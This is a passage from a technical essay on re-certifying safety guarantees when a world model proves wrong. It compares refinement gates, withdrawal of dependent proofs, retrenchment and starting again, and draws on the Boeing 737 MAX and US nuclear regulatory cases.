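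If the engineers store only one core, they may withdraw too much. Suppose they recorded {B, C} for the vehicle. In fog, they would then withdraw the guarantee about obstacles even though the radar still supports it. This is safe but wasteful. They could avoid it by recording every minimal core, but that can be impractical for large models. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) addresses a closely related problem with program proofs, where listing every minimal supporting set is intractable. It collects as many as it can within a fixed number of calls to the verifier, which gives the complete list for the vast majority of programs and a nearly complete list for the rest.

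Withdrawal also requires someone to identify the false assumption. If the vehicle hits a stationary obstacle, every core of that guarantee must contain a false assumption, so either B is false, or C and R both are. The collision alone doesn't show which. If the engineers blame the sensors when the brakes were weak, the false assumption stays in the model, along with the other guarantees that depend on it.

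A core can contain only what somebody wrote as a separate constraint. In Ghassabani and colleagues' method, the initial conditions stay fixed, so they never appear in a core. An assumption can also be built into the choice of variables. If the model stores one permanent position for each obstacle, it has no separate constraint that obstacles stand still, so there is nothing to withdraw when one drives off. But cores can expose some vacuous proofs. If the core of a claim about sensors consists of two axioms about wet brakes, those axioms probably contradict each other.

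The vehicle still has to act after a guarantee lapses. If B is refuted and replaced with braking of 4 m/s², the vehicle could slow to 10 m/s, where it needs 12.5 m to stop and its sensors give 15 m of warning. This requires a new controller with a new proof, but only for the guarantees that lapsed.

### Permitting stated departures

Sometimes engineers want to keep the old model as a reference and state exactly how the new one departs from it. Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton proposed retrenchment for this purpose in 1998. Kolano and colleagues describe retrenchment as a more liberal version of refinement that keeps some of the structure of refinement proofs.

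Retrenchment loosens the step-by-step matching that many refinement proofs use. Déharbe, Gomes and Moreira (2009), in *Refining interfaces*, explain two clauses that retrenchment adds. The "within" clause limits the situations in which the models have to match. The "concedes" clause, or concession, states what may be true instead when they fail to match. Leaving out some details about inputs and outputs, the two requirements are:

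Refinement: if R holds and the new model takes a step, the old model has a step after which R holds again.

Retrenchment requires that if R and W hold and the new model takes a step, the old model has a step after which R holds again or C holds.

Here R means that the states correspond, W is the within clause, and C is the concession. If W is always true and C is always false, the second requirement is the same as the first. If C is always true, almost any new model passes, because the old model only needs to have some step available. How much retrenchment protects therefore depends on what someone writes in C.

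In the vehicle example, a complete stop from at most 12 m/s counts as one step, and R relates states in which the vehicle has the same position and speed in both models. The concession could be "the floor is wet, and the vehicle stops at most 6 m further on than in the old model". Stops of 12 m or less have an exact match in the old model, and the concession covers an 18 m stop because it is 6 m longer than the old model's 12 m stop. The corrected model therefore passes, and the concession gives the engineers a precise record of the change.

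That record shows which old certificates had enough margin. A policy with a braking point of 20 m had 8 m to spare in the old model, so it can absorb the extra 6 m. A policy with a braking point of 15 m had only 3 m to spare, so its guarantee fails.

Under retrenchment, checking single steps is no longer enough to reason about long behaviours. In a refinement, every step restores R, so the next step can rely on it. After a conceded step, R may be false, and the requirement doesn't constrain what the new model does from there. If the vehicle stops 6 m too far on and then drives to its next job, it starts from a position that the old model never predicted. The excess might disappear at the next stop or grow with each one, and establishing which requires a further proof.

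Banach, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step*, accept that retrenchment alone makes it much harder to track how a system's properties change during development. They recommend using it only for the step that needs it, with ordinary refinement before and after. Banach, Jeske and colleagues, in *Retrenching the Purse*, also combine retrenchment with refinement, for an electronic purse called Mondex. The abstract model treats an action as indivisible, but the real protocol carries it out in several steps, which causes problems for balance enquiries.

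A stated departure can also be correct but too large to be useful. Banach, Zhu and colleagues compare a train that brakes smoothly with one whose computer adjusts the brakes at intervals. If the train takes 60 seconds to stop from 30 m/s and the computer adjusts the brakes once a second, their exact formulas give stopping distances of 1,200 m and 1,195 m. Their general bound on the difference, which they call rather crude, grows exponentially with the stopping time and is about 10²⁶ m for this train. Shorter intervals reduce the bound, but only absurdly short ones would make it useful here. A gate that checked only whether somebody had proved a bound would accept this one.

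Déharbe and colleagues avoid retrenchment in their work on smart cards because it allows an implementation to behave in ways that the original specification did not include. That objection is reasonable for a program, but when a world model has an omission error, the purpose of the change is to add those behaviours. Déharbe and colleagues also reported in 2009 that few people used retrenchment and that it had no mature tools.

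### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | What it preserves | What it costs | Which errors it can still lock in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the controller | The safety specification | A new controller and proof, and perhaps less useful behaviour | Errors whose correction leaves no controller that can meet the specification |
| Withdraw dependent guarantees | Every guarantee with at least one intact core | Finding and storing cores, and a fallback for guarantees that lapse | Assumptions that nobody listed separately, or that engineers wrongly clear of blame |
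| Permit stated departures | The match with the old model, except where the concession applies | Writing and proving the concession, and further proofs about what happens afterwards | Departures that the concession doesn't cover |

Rebuilding the controller seems best for the weak brakes, because the vehicle can still avoid obstacles if it brakes at 18 m. Cores would help engineers find the certificates that need a rebuilt controller, and a concession of 6 m would show which certificates have enough margin to remain valid.

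The forklift that can reach the vehicle wherever it waits is a harder case. If the specification says that nothing ever strikes the vehicle, a gate that requires a rebuilt controller rejects every accurate model. Withdrawal can accept the correction if "forklift drivers keep clear" was a listed assumption. The vehicle then loses that guarantee, but the guarantee was already false. Retrenchment can also accept the correction if someone is willing to write a concession that allows collisions.

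All three approaches still accept the untested claim that the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s². A model update can put that figure into the equations and verify a controller that brakes at 9 m. Adding the figure as a constraint leaves every core intact, and as a refinement it passes the retrenchment test without using the concession. Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm and Feng and colleagues' shield are stricter at run time. The algorithm relies on stronger brakes only after an observation has contradicted its weak-brake models, and the shield does so only after measurements have tightened its bounds. But neither checks its starting models or bounds against evidence. Making a gate preserve less lets more corrections through, but it does not stop unwarranted loosening.

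## When is it better to certify again from scratch?

Engineers who certify again from scratch build a new world model M′ from the evidence and prove M′(π) ⊆ S for each policy π they want to use. M′ doesn't have to refine the old model M, and the new proofs can't use any old certificate or proved result. By contrast, rebuilding the controller, withdrawing the guarantees that depended on a mistake, and permitting stated departures all keep something from the old proofs.

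### What to discard and what to keep

Starting again does not mean deleting everything. The division below is an original proposal, with examples from the vehicle with weak brakes.

| Item | What to do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Old world model | Archive it, but don't use it as a premise | The model in which braking is always at least 6 m/s² |
| Certificates and lemmas | Treat them as unproved | "Braking at 15 m avoids the obstacle" |
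| Proof scripts | Reuse them as drafts | The steps that derive a stopping distance from v²/(2B) |
| Assumptions | Find evidence for each one again | "The camera detects every obstacle at least 15 m ahead" |
| Hazard list | Keep every entry as a question for the new model | "A forklift backs into the vehicle" |
| Recorded observations | Keep the raw readings, with dates and conditions | "Tuesday's stop on a wet floor took 18 m" |
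| Safety specification | Keep it unless the people who agreed to it change it | "The vehicle never hits a person" |

Old proof scripts are safe to reuse because the proof checker tests every step against the new axioms. If a script relies on the vehicle stopping within 12 m, it fails at the step that uses that assumption, so the engineers can see where the new proof needs work.

Recorded observations remain accurate even if the old model was wrong, but they may no longer describe the vehicle, for example if somebody has since replaced the brakes. Engineers should also set some readings aside while they build the new model, because readings used to build a model are poor evidence for it unless the statistical test accounts for the reuse.

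### What starting again gains and what it can lose

If engineers certify again from scratch, the new model doesn't have to keep the old one's omissions, so it can include weak stops on wet floors. They might still leave these out, but only by making the same mistake again.

A team that certifies again from scratch may leave out something the old model got right. Suppose the old model includes tall loads, which can topple if the vehicle brakes fully in a turn. Somebody added this hazard years ago, and the team writing the new model doesn't know why. The team has good data on wet floors, but all of it comes from straight runs with an empty vehicle, so the new model doesn't include loads. A policy that brakes fully in turns then gets a certificate. The proof is valid and the braking figures are right, but the vehicle can still drop a crate on somebody.

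For a policy π, the dropped hazards are the unacceptable behaviours that the old model allows and the new one doesn't:

D(π) = M(π) \ (M′(π) ∪ S)

If the new model only widens the old one, D(π) is empty. An inclusion gate does not solve the problem of forgotten hazards, because a refinement can drop many of them.

A better remedy is to make the engineers explain every hazard they drop. This could work as follows:

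1. For each entry on the old hazard list, the engineers store at least one example behaviour, such as a crate toppling in a turn.
2. They translate the example into the new model's terms and check whether the new model allows it.
3. If it does, the hazard is still in the model and the new proofs have to deal with it.
4. If it doesn't, or if the new model has no way to describe the example, somebody has to explain why, with evidence.
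5. If nobody can, the hazard goes back into the model.

A good explanation would be that the warehouse now carries only flat loads and a barrier at the loading bay stops anything taller. It would not be good enough to say that no crate has ever fallen, because the old rule against braking in turns may be the reason.

This procedure can't find a hazard that nobody listed. The new model could also allow the stored example but leave out a worse version of it, so engineers should store the worst examples they know of.

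### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented failure of inherited certification. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it by amending the certificate of the previous 737, in a line that goes back to 1967. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the crashes killed 346 people and that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the flight control system blamed for them.

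The FAA then asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine the certification. Much of the panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concerns the changed product rule, which sets how much of an approved design a manufacturer must reassess after changing it. Changed parts, and any parts the change affects, normally have to meet the latest safety standards. An older standard can still apply if the change is not significant, if it doesn't affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. For the MAX, about 40 regulations had exceptions of this kind.

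This rule is closer to selective withdrawal of proofs than to a refinement gate. It reopens whatever a change affects and lets the rest stand, so the result depends heavily on what counts as "affected". The MAX had new software called MCAS, which countered the aircraft's tendency to pitch up in some conditions. The plane's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, were the same as on the previous model. No change affected them, so they fell outside the focus of the certification. Both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between those sensors and MCAS. The panel therefore recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

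A record of which proofs depend on which assumptions could fail in the same way. Whether a faulty sensor is tolerable depends on how other systems use its readings. Unless somebody has listed those uses as an assumption, the record won't change when new software starts to act on the readings.

MCAS also changed during certification. Boeing designed it for high-speed turns and then modified it for low speeds. This made it much more aggressive, but Boeing did not consistently update the hazard assessments. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking closely enough whether they still applied.

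One assumption in Boeing's hazard assessment was that a pilot who felt high control forces would act immediately to reduce them, for example by re-trimming the aircraft. The crews on the accident flights did not respond that way. In world-model terms, this was an omission error, because the assessment left out slower or different responses.

Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX from scratch would not necessarily have corrected the assumption that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction. The assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, and Boeing used it for other aircraft too, so a new certificate under the same guidance could have rested on it as well. Re-certification removes inherited errors only if engineers look for new evidence for the assumptions as well as writing new proofs. After the first crash, the FAA's immediate response was to give crews a procedure to follow, which still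 relied on the pilots, and the second crash came four months later.

The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It thought the rule worked for separate, well-defined changes but did not adequately address human factors or the way changes accumulate and interact. Members recommended starting from the position that "the whole aircraft is assumed affected by the change(s) until substantiated otherwise". This is the nearest precedent for making engineers explain each dropped hazard, since both put the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave something out. Members also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design needs a new certificate, because none existed.

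The crashes show that a review can follow the rules for inheriting approval and still miss a fatal interaction. They don't establish what a refinement gate would have done, or whether a full re-certification would have prevented them.

### Can a learned model have unaffected parts?

A written world model has separate axioms that engineers can compare between versions. A model learned by a neural network may have no parts they can compare this way, since retraining it on wet floors can also change its predictions about dry floors.

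Such side effects can spread widely in language models. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) had developers declare before training which inputs an update should affect, and counted any decision that changed elsewhere as leakage. When updates for a particular subject or policy were made with a common training method that uses few resources, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside its area, but accuracy there rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a test of overall accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem.

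Regulators already accept some changes that developers declare in advance. The EU's AI Act exempts certain predetermined changes from reassessment, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify future modifications in a plan. As Usama and Qadir point out, such rules depend on evidence that the update changed only what the developer declared.

They also found that developers can produce this evidence by training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on a range of unlabelled prompts. A few hundred to a few thousand samples can then be enough to certify that leakage is at most 5%. The experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions, and the method did not work for open-ended chat. Like refinement gates, the method discourages beneficial changes as well as harmful ones, because both count as leakage. A model trained to copy its predecessor outside the declared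 area will tend to copy its mistakes there.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that direct evidence for automatic re-certification of continuously updated systems "remains sparse". Most of the studies it examines test a single release or a single switch between controllers, so they can't show whether safety survives a long series of updates. Papers on adapting a world model to new conditions don't show this either, because a model can adapt successfully and still lose a safety property.

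Wang and colleagues describe what different updates can invalidate. A new model of how the world changes can undermine safety margins and filters that engineers set using the old one. A new measure of cost can change how the system ranks plans, and new sensors can break timing guarantees. They recommend comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of tests and on newly discovered hazards, with pass marks set before anyone sees the final results. They say re-certification should then revisit every affected claim and assumption. They present this as a recommendation that nobody has yet validated, and reviewers who must decide which claims are "affected" could repeat the mistake made in the 737 MAX review.

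### How much does cheaper proof change?

The usual reason not to certify again from scratch is the amount of work it takes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of the kernel's code. Anyone who had to repeat that much work after every change to a world model would have a strong reason to want a gate.

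AI has since made many proofs much less work to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") describes how Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into formal specifications, then proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions, with a separate tool, Rocq, checking the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the program and wrote a new proof for the repaired version, which is re-certification on a small scale.

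These 123 results are weaker than seL4's, because proving that a program doesn't crash establishes much less than proving that it does everything its specification requires. They also cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a modelled Linux environment.

Other projects suggest a similar fall in the work a proof requires. In July 2025 the blockchain developer Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The company says in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that it would not be surprised if AI agents could now do over 95% of that proof, which would leave people with less than a day's work. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from one proof language to another and proved the translations correct. This would help engineers who want to start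 again in a different proof language, although they would still have to deal with the remainder, which for this textbook was about 38 statements.

Suppose the operator with four hundred certified policies needs one person-week to certify each policy by hand and ten to prove a refinement. Each change to the model then takes 400 person-weeks of work without a gate and 10 with one, so the gate saves 390. If AI cuts all these times by 95%, the work falls to 20 person-weeks without a gate and half a person-week with one, and the gate saves 19.5.

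The gate still takes one-fortieth of the work per change, but a blocked correction does as much harm as before. An operator might accept a slightly wrong model to save 390 weeks of work, but keeping a wrong figure for the brakes is much harder to justify when it saves only 19.5. Reducing the work of proof therefore considerably weakens the labor-saving argument for a gate. It doesn't affect the other two arguments, that a gate catches unnoticed edits and lets designers make lasting promises to stakeholders.

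Certifying again from scratch does not make the world model true. An AI could re-certify all four hundred policies very quickly from the untested braking figure of 8 m/s², and every proof would pass. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it. This is right about the steps of a proof, but not about the assumptions it starts from.

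Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an extreme case of fast proof, in which AI agents produced a machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Because the theorem is about whole numbers, the work required no physical measurements, unlike a proof about brakes.

### The cost of checking against reality

If proof comes to take almost no effort, gathering evidence about the world will be most of the work. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best figures on reusing such evidence. When an agent's world model predicts that a new behaviour would be better than the current one, the paper's method approves the change only if the predicted gain is larger than the possible error in the model. An audit bounds that error by repeatedly trying actions in the real environment and recording what happens.

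The "real" environment in the experiment was a small simulation with eight combinations of state and action to audit. The agent made 200 comparisons between behaviours. One audit shared by all the comparisons needed 664 queries, or 83 for each combination. A fresh audit for every comparison needed 350,400 queries in total, or 1,752 per audit. Each fresh audit needed more queries than the shared one because it had to meet a stricter standard to keep the chance of any wrong approval across all 200 below 5%.

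If each query were a five-minute braking test, the shared audit would take about 55 hours, while the fresh audits would take more than three years of continuous testing. This difference shows the benefit of reusing data. It doesn't count against certifying again, because re-certification happens once for each new model, whereas the fresh audits were repeated for every comparison. The shared audit also records how the environment behaves, whatever model the agent uses, so engineers can use it to test many new models. They can even test models they fitted to the audit data, because the error bound allows for this.

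The audit holds without adjustment only while the environment stays the same. If engineers know that outcomes have drifted by at most a certain amount, they can add that amount to the error bound, so the old audit might still cover brakes that wear at a known rate. A new task, or drift of unknown size, requires new evidence, as when a forklift appears in an aisle that used to be empty.

Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of queries an audit needs. The number grows with the inverse square of the difference that the audit has to detect, so halving the difference requires about four times as many queries. Rare harms also require many trials. To show from trials alone, with 95% confidence, that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a case, and faster theorem proving doesn't reduce that number.

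Engineers could save tests by concentrating on the few transitions that matter most. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to certify what an agent knows about one transition at a time, based on which of two goals it chooses to pursue. The paper's theorem can give a tight bound on the agent's error for that transition, even if its model is wrong elsewhere. But the algorithm needs the transition's true probability as an input, which is what the engineers are trying to find out in the case of weak brakes.

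### Conditions that favour starting again

In practice, the main alternative is to withdraw and replace only the guarantees that depended on the mistake. Suppose a false assumption affects 120 of the 400 certificates. Replacing only those requires five weeks of tracing dependencies. Engineers who start again can skip the tracing, but they also have to prove the other 280 certificates and spend six weeks reviewing the hazard list. If each proof takes a week, starting again takes 281 weeks longer. If AI cuts the time per proof by 95%, it takes 15 weeks longer. That delay may be reasonable for a system that can kill people, because starting again protects against a dependency that nobody recorded.

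Starting again makes most sense when the mistake affects the whole model. For example, most of the certificates may depend on the choice to store one permanent position for each obstacle. Selective withdrawal would then either miss the problem or remove nearly every certificate.

Certifying again from scratch also makes sense when engineers can't find the false assumption. Zhu and colleagues proved that watching a system fail, however many times, may not reveal whether its world model or its way of making decisions is at fault. But in 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in the effect of one untried action, they found that testing that action raised the share of correct diagnoses from about 50% to 100%. Engineers should therefore try targeted tests before they give up on finding the fault.

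A long run of small updates is another good reason to certify again from scratch, even if each one passed its own review. The certification of the 737 MAX suggests that reviewers can assess changes one by one and miss their combined effect. The same applies to a learned model if nobody has tested what its updates changed outside their intended area.

Starting again is a poor choice if the old observations are missing or out of date and new ones would be dangerous to collect. It is also a poor choice if the system can neither stop nor run safely on something else while engineers prepare the new proofs. If the old model is the only record of the known hazards, the engineers should extract a list of them before retiring it.

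## How could an exception channel admit evidence the gate would reject?

Recertifying from scratch may take weeks, and the system has to act on some model in the meantime. It can't safely rely on the old model once somebody has recorded a behaviour that the model rules out, but the inclusion form of the gate rejects every model that allows that behaviour. An exception channel is a defined procedure that lets such evidence change the world model even though the gate would reject the change.

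No published design appears to attach an exception channel to a refinement gate, so the procedure below is an original proposal. Most of its parts have precedents. US nuclear regulators have handled errors in accident models in a similar way for decades, and two papers from 2026 propose safeguards for AI agents that would help against forged evidence.

### From a witness to a revised model

The channel opens when someone records a witness, an observation that is impossible according to the current world model. The deadlines below are suggestions for the vehicle with weak brakes. Other systems might need much shorter ones.

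| Step | Who may act | Evidence needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and authenticate the witness | The runtime monitor, or any member of staff | A signed reading with its time, place and conditions | At once |
| Suspend the certificates that depend on the refuted assumption | The monitor, automatically | One authenticated witness | Before the next action |
| Switch to an interim model or make a safe stop | The control system, using options that engineers verified in advance | A certificate for the chosen option | Before the next action |
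| Confirm or dispute the witness | Engineers who did not build the old model | Readings from at least two independent sources | 3 days |
| Prove and review a revised model | Engineers write it and independent reviewers approve it | New proofs, new tests and a replay of every recorded witness | 30 days |
| Close the exception | The reviewers | An approved model, or proof that the witness was false | 60 days |

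A signature on a reading can show which sensor produced it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reading is true. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that a misconfigured sensor can validly sign a misleading observation. One authenticated witness is therefore enough to suspend certificates, which engineers can reinstate later, but it shouldn't be enough to change the model permanently.

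The monitor needs a record of which assumptions each guarantee relies on so that it can suspend the right certificates. Without this record, or if nobody can tell which assumption the witness refutes, the monitor should suspend every certificate that might be affected. A gate in the theorem form also has to drop the suspended theorems from its list, or it would reject the revised model.

When a deadline passes with the work unfinished, the system should keep using the interim model while someone more senior decides. If it went back to the old model by default, anyone who wanted that model back would only have to wait.

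With the inclusion form, the gate could also readmit the old model after the exception closes. The old model refines any model that widened it, so the gate would accept it if someone proposed it again the next day. To prevent this, the reviewers should keep each confirmed witness permanently and require every later model to allow it. The old braking model would fail this test because it forbids the recorded stop at 4 m/s². A refinement that passes the test still needs its own evidence to justify it.

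### What can the system rely on in the meantime?

When a witness first arrives, engineers don't know whether the old model or the sensor is wrong. The union of the old model and a draft of the new one is a natural interim model because, by the earlier result about unions, a policy that is safe in the union is safe whichever model is right. Under the union, the vehicle brakes 18 m from an obstacle on a wet floor.

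The draft has to go beyond the witness, since after one stop at 4 m/s² the next could be weaker. Nobody can write and verify a good draft between one action and the next, so engineers should prepare some in advance. They could verify controllers for braking of at least 5, 4 and 3 m/s², with each model allowing everything the previous one allows. After a witness, the system would switch to a prepared model that allows the recorded behaviour with some margin. If none does, as when a forklift appears and no prepared model includes forklifts, the system has to stop.

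A prepared controller may also arrive too late, because its certificate covers only certain starting states and the vehicle may already be outside them. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s and is 14 m from an obstacle when the witness arrives. In the old model it can stop with 2 m to spare, but in the draft, where braking is 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s even under full braking. No policy from that state is safe in the union. Full braking is the best choice because it avoids the collision if the old model is right and makes it less severe if the draft is right.

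When no policy is safe in the interim model, the system needs a ranking of bad outcomes, and people should agree on it before an emergency. They can sometimes avoid having to choose between bad outcomes by making the old assumption true for a while, for example by closing an aisle to forklifts while engineers revise the model.

A safe stop is a policy and needs a certificate like any other. The vehicle's stop relies on the same brakes that the witness gives reason to doubt. In other systems, stopping itself does harm. He and Yu give the example of a database with copies on three servers, whose main server stops answering queries. If the main server has crashed, the remedy is to promote a copy to replace it. If it is healthy but cut off from part of the network, promoting a copy leaves two main servers that can accept conflicting changes. Doing nothing avoids that conflict but leaves the database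 unusable if the main server has crashed.

He and Yu recommend a third option, a read-only check that distinguishes between the possible explanations, such as contacting the server over a separate management connection. An interim model should allow such checks wherever they can do no harm. For instance, the vehicle could test its brakes in an empty aisle.

Engineers also have to check a fallback against all the guarantees together. He and Yu show that a system may be able to keep either of two guarantees forever even though no sequence of actions keeps both. The mine with high water and methane is such a case. A fallback checked against each guarantee separately would look safe until both dangers appeared at once.

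### Errors in a reactor's accident model

A nuclear reactor can't simply stop either, because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and has to be cooled. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to replace it. Nobody can test this system by breaking the largest pipe in a working plant, so US operators have to show by calculation that it would be adequate.

The US regulation governing these calculations is 10 CFR 50.46, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, published online in the eCFR. The term "evaluation model" covers the computer programs, assumptions and parameter values together. Using that model, the operator must show that the metal cladding around the fuel never gets hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,204°C). The regulation also limits how much of the cladding can oxidise and how much hydrogen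 it can produce, and requires the core to remain coolable.

The evaluation model is much like a world model, the limits are like a safety specification, and a calculation that stays within them is like a certificate, though not a formal proof. The regulation accounts for errors in the model by requiring operators to estimate how much each change or error affects the calculated peak temperature and report the estimates to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least once a year.

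An error is significant if it changes the peak temperature by more than 50°F from the result of the last acceptable model. Several errors are also significant together if their absolute temperature changes add up to more than 50°F. The operator must then report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Unless the plant already has an approved scheduling system, NRC staff set the schedule within 60 days of receiving the proposal.

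If a correction takes the result over one of the limits, the operator must also propose immediate steps to show that the plant complies or to make it comply. Some invented figures show how these rules combine:

| Calculated peak before | Corrections | Calculated peak after | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900°F | +20°F | 1,920°F | Include it in the annual report |
| 1,900°F | +30°F and −30°F | 1,900°F | Report within 30 days and propose a schedule |
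| 1,900°F | +80°F | 1,980°F | Report within 30 days and propose a schedule |
| 2,180°F | +30°F | 2,210°F | Report the event and propose immediate steps |

The two 30°F corrections cancel out, but they still show that the model was wrong twice. Adding up their sizes regardless of direction keeps the cancellation from hiding those errors. An exception channel could keep a similar running total, so that many small exceptions trigger a full review even if each looks harmless.

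The regulation doesn't require a corrected model to preserve the old model's results. If a correction adds 80°F to the peak temperature, the operator only has to show that the new figure is still below 2,200°F. Until the new analysis is finished, the old result plus the estimated correction serves as a rough interim model.

A well-known correction of this kind concerned the thermal conductivity of fuel. Uranium dioxide pellets conduct heat less well the more energy they have produced, but some older computer models left this effect out. They therefore underestimated how hot used pellets are and how much heat they hold when an accident begins, which can make the calculated peak cladding temperature too low. The NRC alerted operators to the problem in 2009 and 2011.

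An inclusion gate would have blocked this correction because the correction adds higher temperatures to the model. A theorem gate that listed only "the peak stays below 2,200°F" would accept a corrected peak of 2,100°F, but it would reject that peak if the list also included the old calculated peak of 2,000°F as an upper bound.

Changing the regulation takes much longer than reporting an error. The NRC proposed amendments in March 1987 in response to considerable research since the regulation was first published in 1974. They took effect in October 1988, about 19 months after the proposal (NRC, 1988). This difference in speed is sensible because a new fact about fuel should reach the model quickly, while a new rule about which models are acceptable deserves a long public discussion.

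In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting operators make some changes to their methods of analysis without prior review, if they adopt an acceptable programme for validating models and measuring uncertainty. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes this as a shift from reviewing each model to reviewing the process that makes models credible. An exception channel that worked this way would close exceptions faster, but no outside reviewer would check each revised model.

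### An error that stayed open for nine years

The 30-day and 60-day deadlines apply to the report and the schedule, but 10 CFR 50.46 sets no fixed deadline for finishing the new analysis. A case outside that regulation shows what can happen when nobody enforces a deadline.

Engineers at two Illinois plants, Byron and Braidwood, calculated how much pressure would build up in certain rooms if a steam pipe broke. They used the steam's internal energy when they should have used its enthalpy, which also includes the work of pushing the steam out of the pipe. The internal energy was about 13% lower, according to the petition that later raised the matter, so the calculation underestimated the energy entering the rooms.

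Staff at the plants recorded the error on 30 June 2008, according to a proposed decision on that petition (NRC, 2018). In February 2013, the plants' operator, Exelon, hired a contractor to revise the calculation, and it received a draft that November. When NRC inspectors visited in late 2017, the error was still in the official analysis. The NRC found that Exelon had broken a rule requiring prompt correction. Exelon had by then concluded that debris from the rooms would not disable any safety equipment, and the inspectors raised no concerns about that evaluation.

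Recording a witness therefore isn't enough, even if everyone agrees that it is right. The plants' official analysis still contained an acknowledged error for nine years. If the first step of an exception channel also suspends the certificates, the system stays restricted until the correction is finished, which gives the operator a reason to finish it.

### Correcting a mistake or changing the standard?

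A dispute at the same two plants was about what counts as a correction. Under its backfit rule, the NRC normally has to compare costs and benefits to justify a new demand on a plant it has already approved. *Backfit Strategy Developments* (2016), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the compliance exception removes this requirement if a plant fails to meet a known and established standard because of an omission or a mistake of fact. A new interpretation of the standard doesn't qualify.

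The dispute was about the safety valves on the pressurizer, the tank that controls a reactor's pressure. If the emergency cooling system starts by accident, it can fill this tank, and the valves may have to release water instead of steam. If a valve then sticks open, coolant escapes and a minor event could become a serious one. NRC staff had approved Exelon's analyses of such events in 2001 and 2004. In 2015 they decided the approvals were wrong and used the compliance exception to order changes.

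Exelon appealed in December 2015 and lost in May 2016. According to a draft report by an NRC review panel, the staff argued that the earlier reviewers had understood the valves to be qualified for water "when, in fact, they were not". In a second appeal that June, Exelon replied that the NRC had approved the analysis twice. In the draft report, the panel took the view that no established standard on the point existed in 2001 or 2004.

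The NRC's executive director for operations granted the appeal on 15 September 2016. According to Morgan Lewis, he repeatedly acknowledged the technical issues but found no omission or mistake of fact, so the staff could not use the exception. The NRC's *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations* (2016) includes a 48-page assessment of how often the reactor core might be damaged. The NRC had also studied the physical risk, then, but the director decided the appeal on whether the exception applied.

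In a commentary on a campaign group's website, Miranda (2019) describes a September 2017 NRC staff memorandum that cites several tests indicating that releasing water damages the valves. Miranda concludes that no operator except Exelon can now claim that these valves can release water. This is a critic's reading, but it shows how an approval can remain in force after the factual belief behind it has been abandoned.

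The backfit rule is rightly meant to stop regulators from withdrawing an approval just because they have changed their minds, since operators spend large sums relying on it. A refinement gate is meant to give stakeholders similar assurance. Correcting a mistake corresponds to changing the world model, and adopting a new standard corresponds to changing the safety specification. Whether a valve still closes after releasing water is a question about the world, while how much testing a valve needs is a question about the standard. The word "qualified" covers both questions, which helps explain why the parties could argue about it for so long.

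For an AI system, the exception channel should change only the world model. Anyone who wants to change the specification should have to go back to the people who agreed to it. An authenticated observation that contradicts the model should be enough to open the channel, even if no one was at fault. The channel should not copy the test for a mistake of fact, because that test depends on what reviewers knew when they gave their approval. If the vehicle's brakes have worn down since certification, the model is wrong even though the original reviewers made no mistake.

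### Forged evidence

An exception channel that lets sensor evidence change the world model also lets forged evidence change it. If no sensor reading can change the model, an attacker who controls a sensor can't change it either. A designer might therefore prefer a strict gate with a safe stop. When a reading contradicts the model, the system stops until people work out what happened. This is simpler than an exception channel and prevents the system from adopting a false model while it is running.

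For a warehouse vehicle this objection may well be right, because a stopped vehicle does little harm and engineers can examine it the same afternoon. But a forged reading can still trigger the stop under the strict design. The design also still needs an exception. If the witness was genuine, the engineers need a wider model before they restart the vehicle, and the gate will reject that model. They will then have to override the gate, and following a written procedure is safer than improvising.

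A strict gate also does harm when the system needs to act. In a pilot by He and Yu, five language models handled 40 simulated incidents in computing infrastructure, and a strict verifier checked each proposed action. The verifier blocked every unsafe action, but it also blocked the needed action in all 19 incidents that called for one, and it never ran a diagnostic check.

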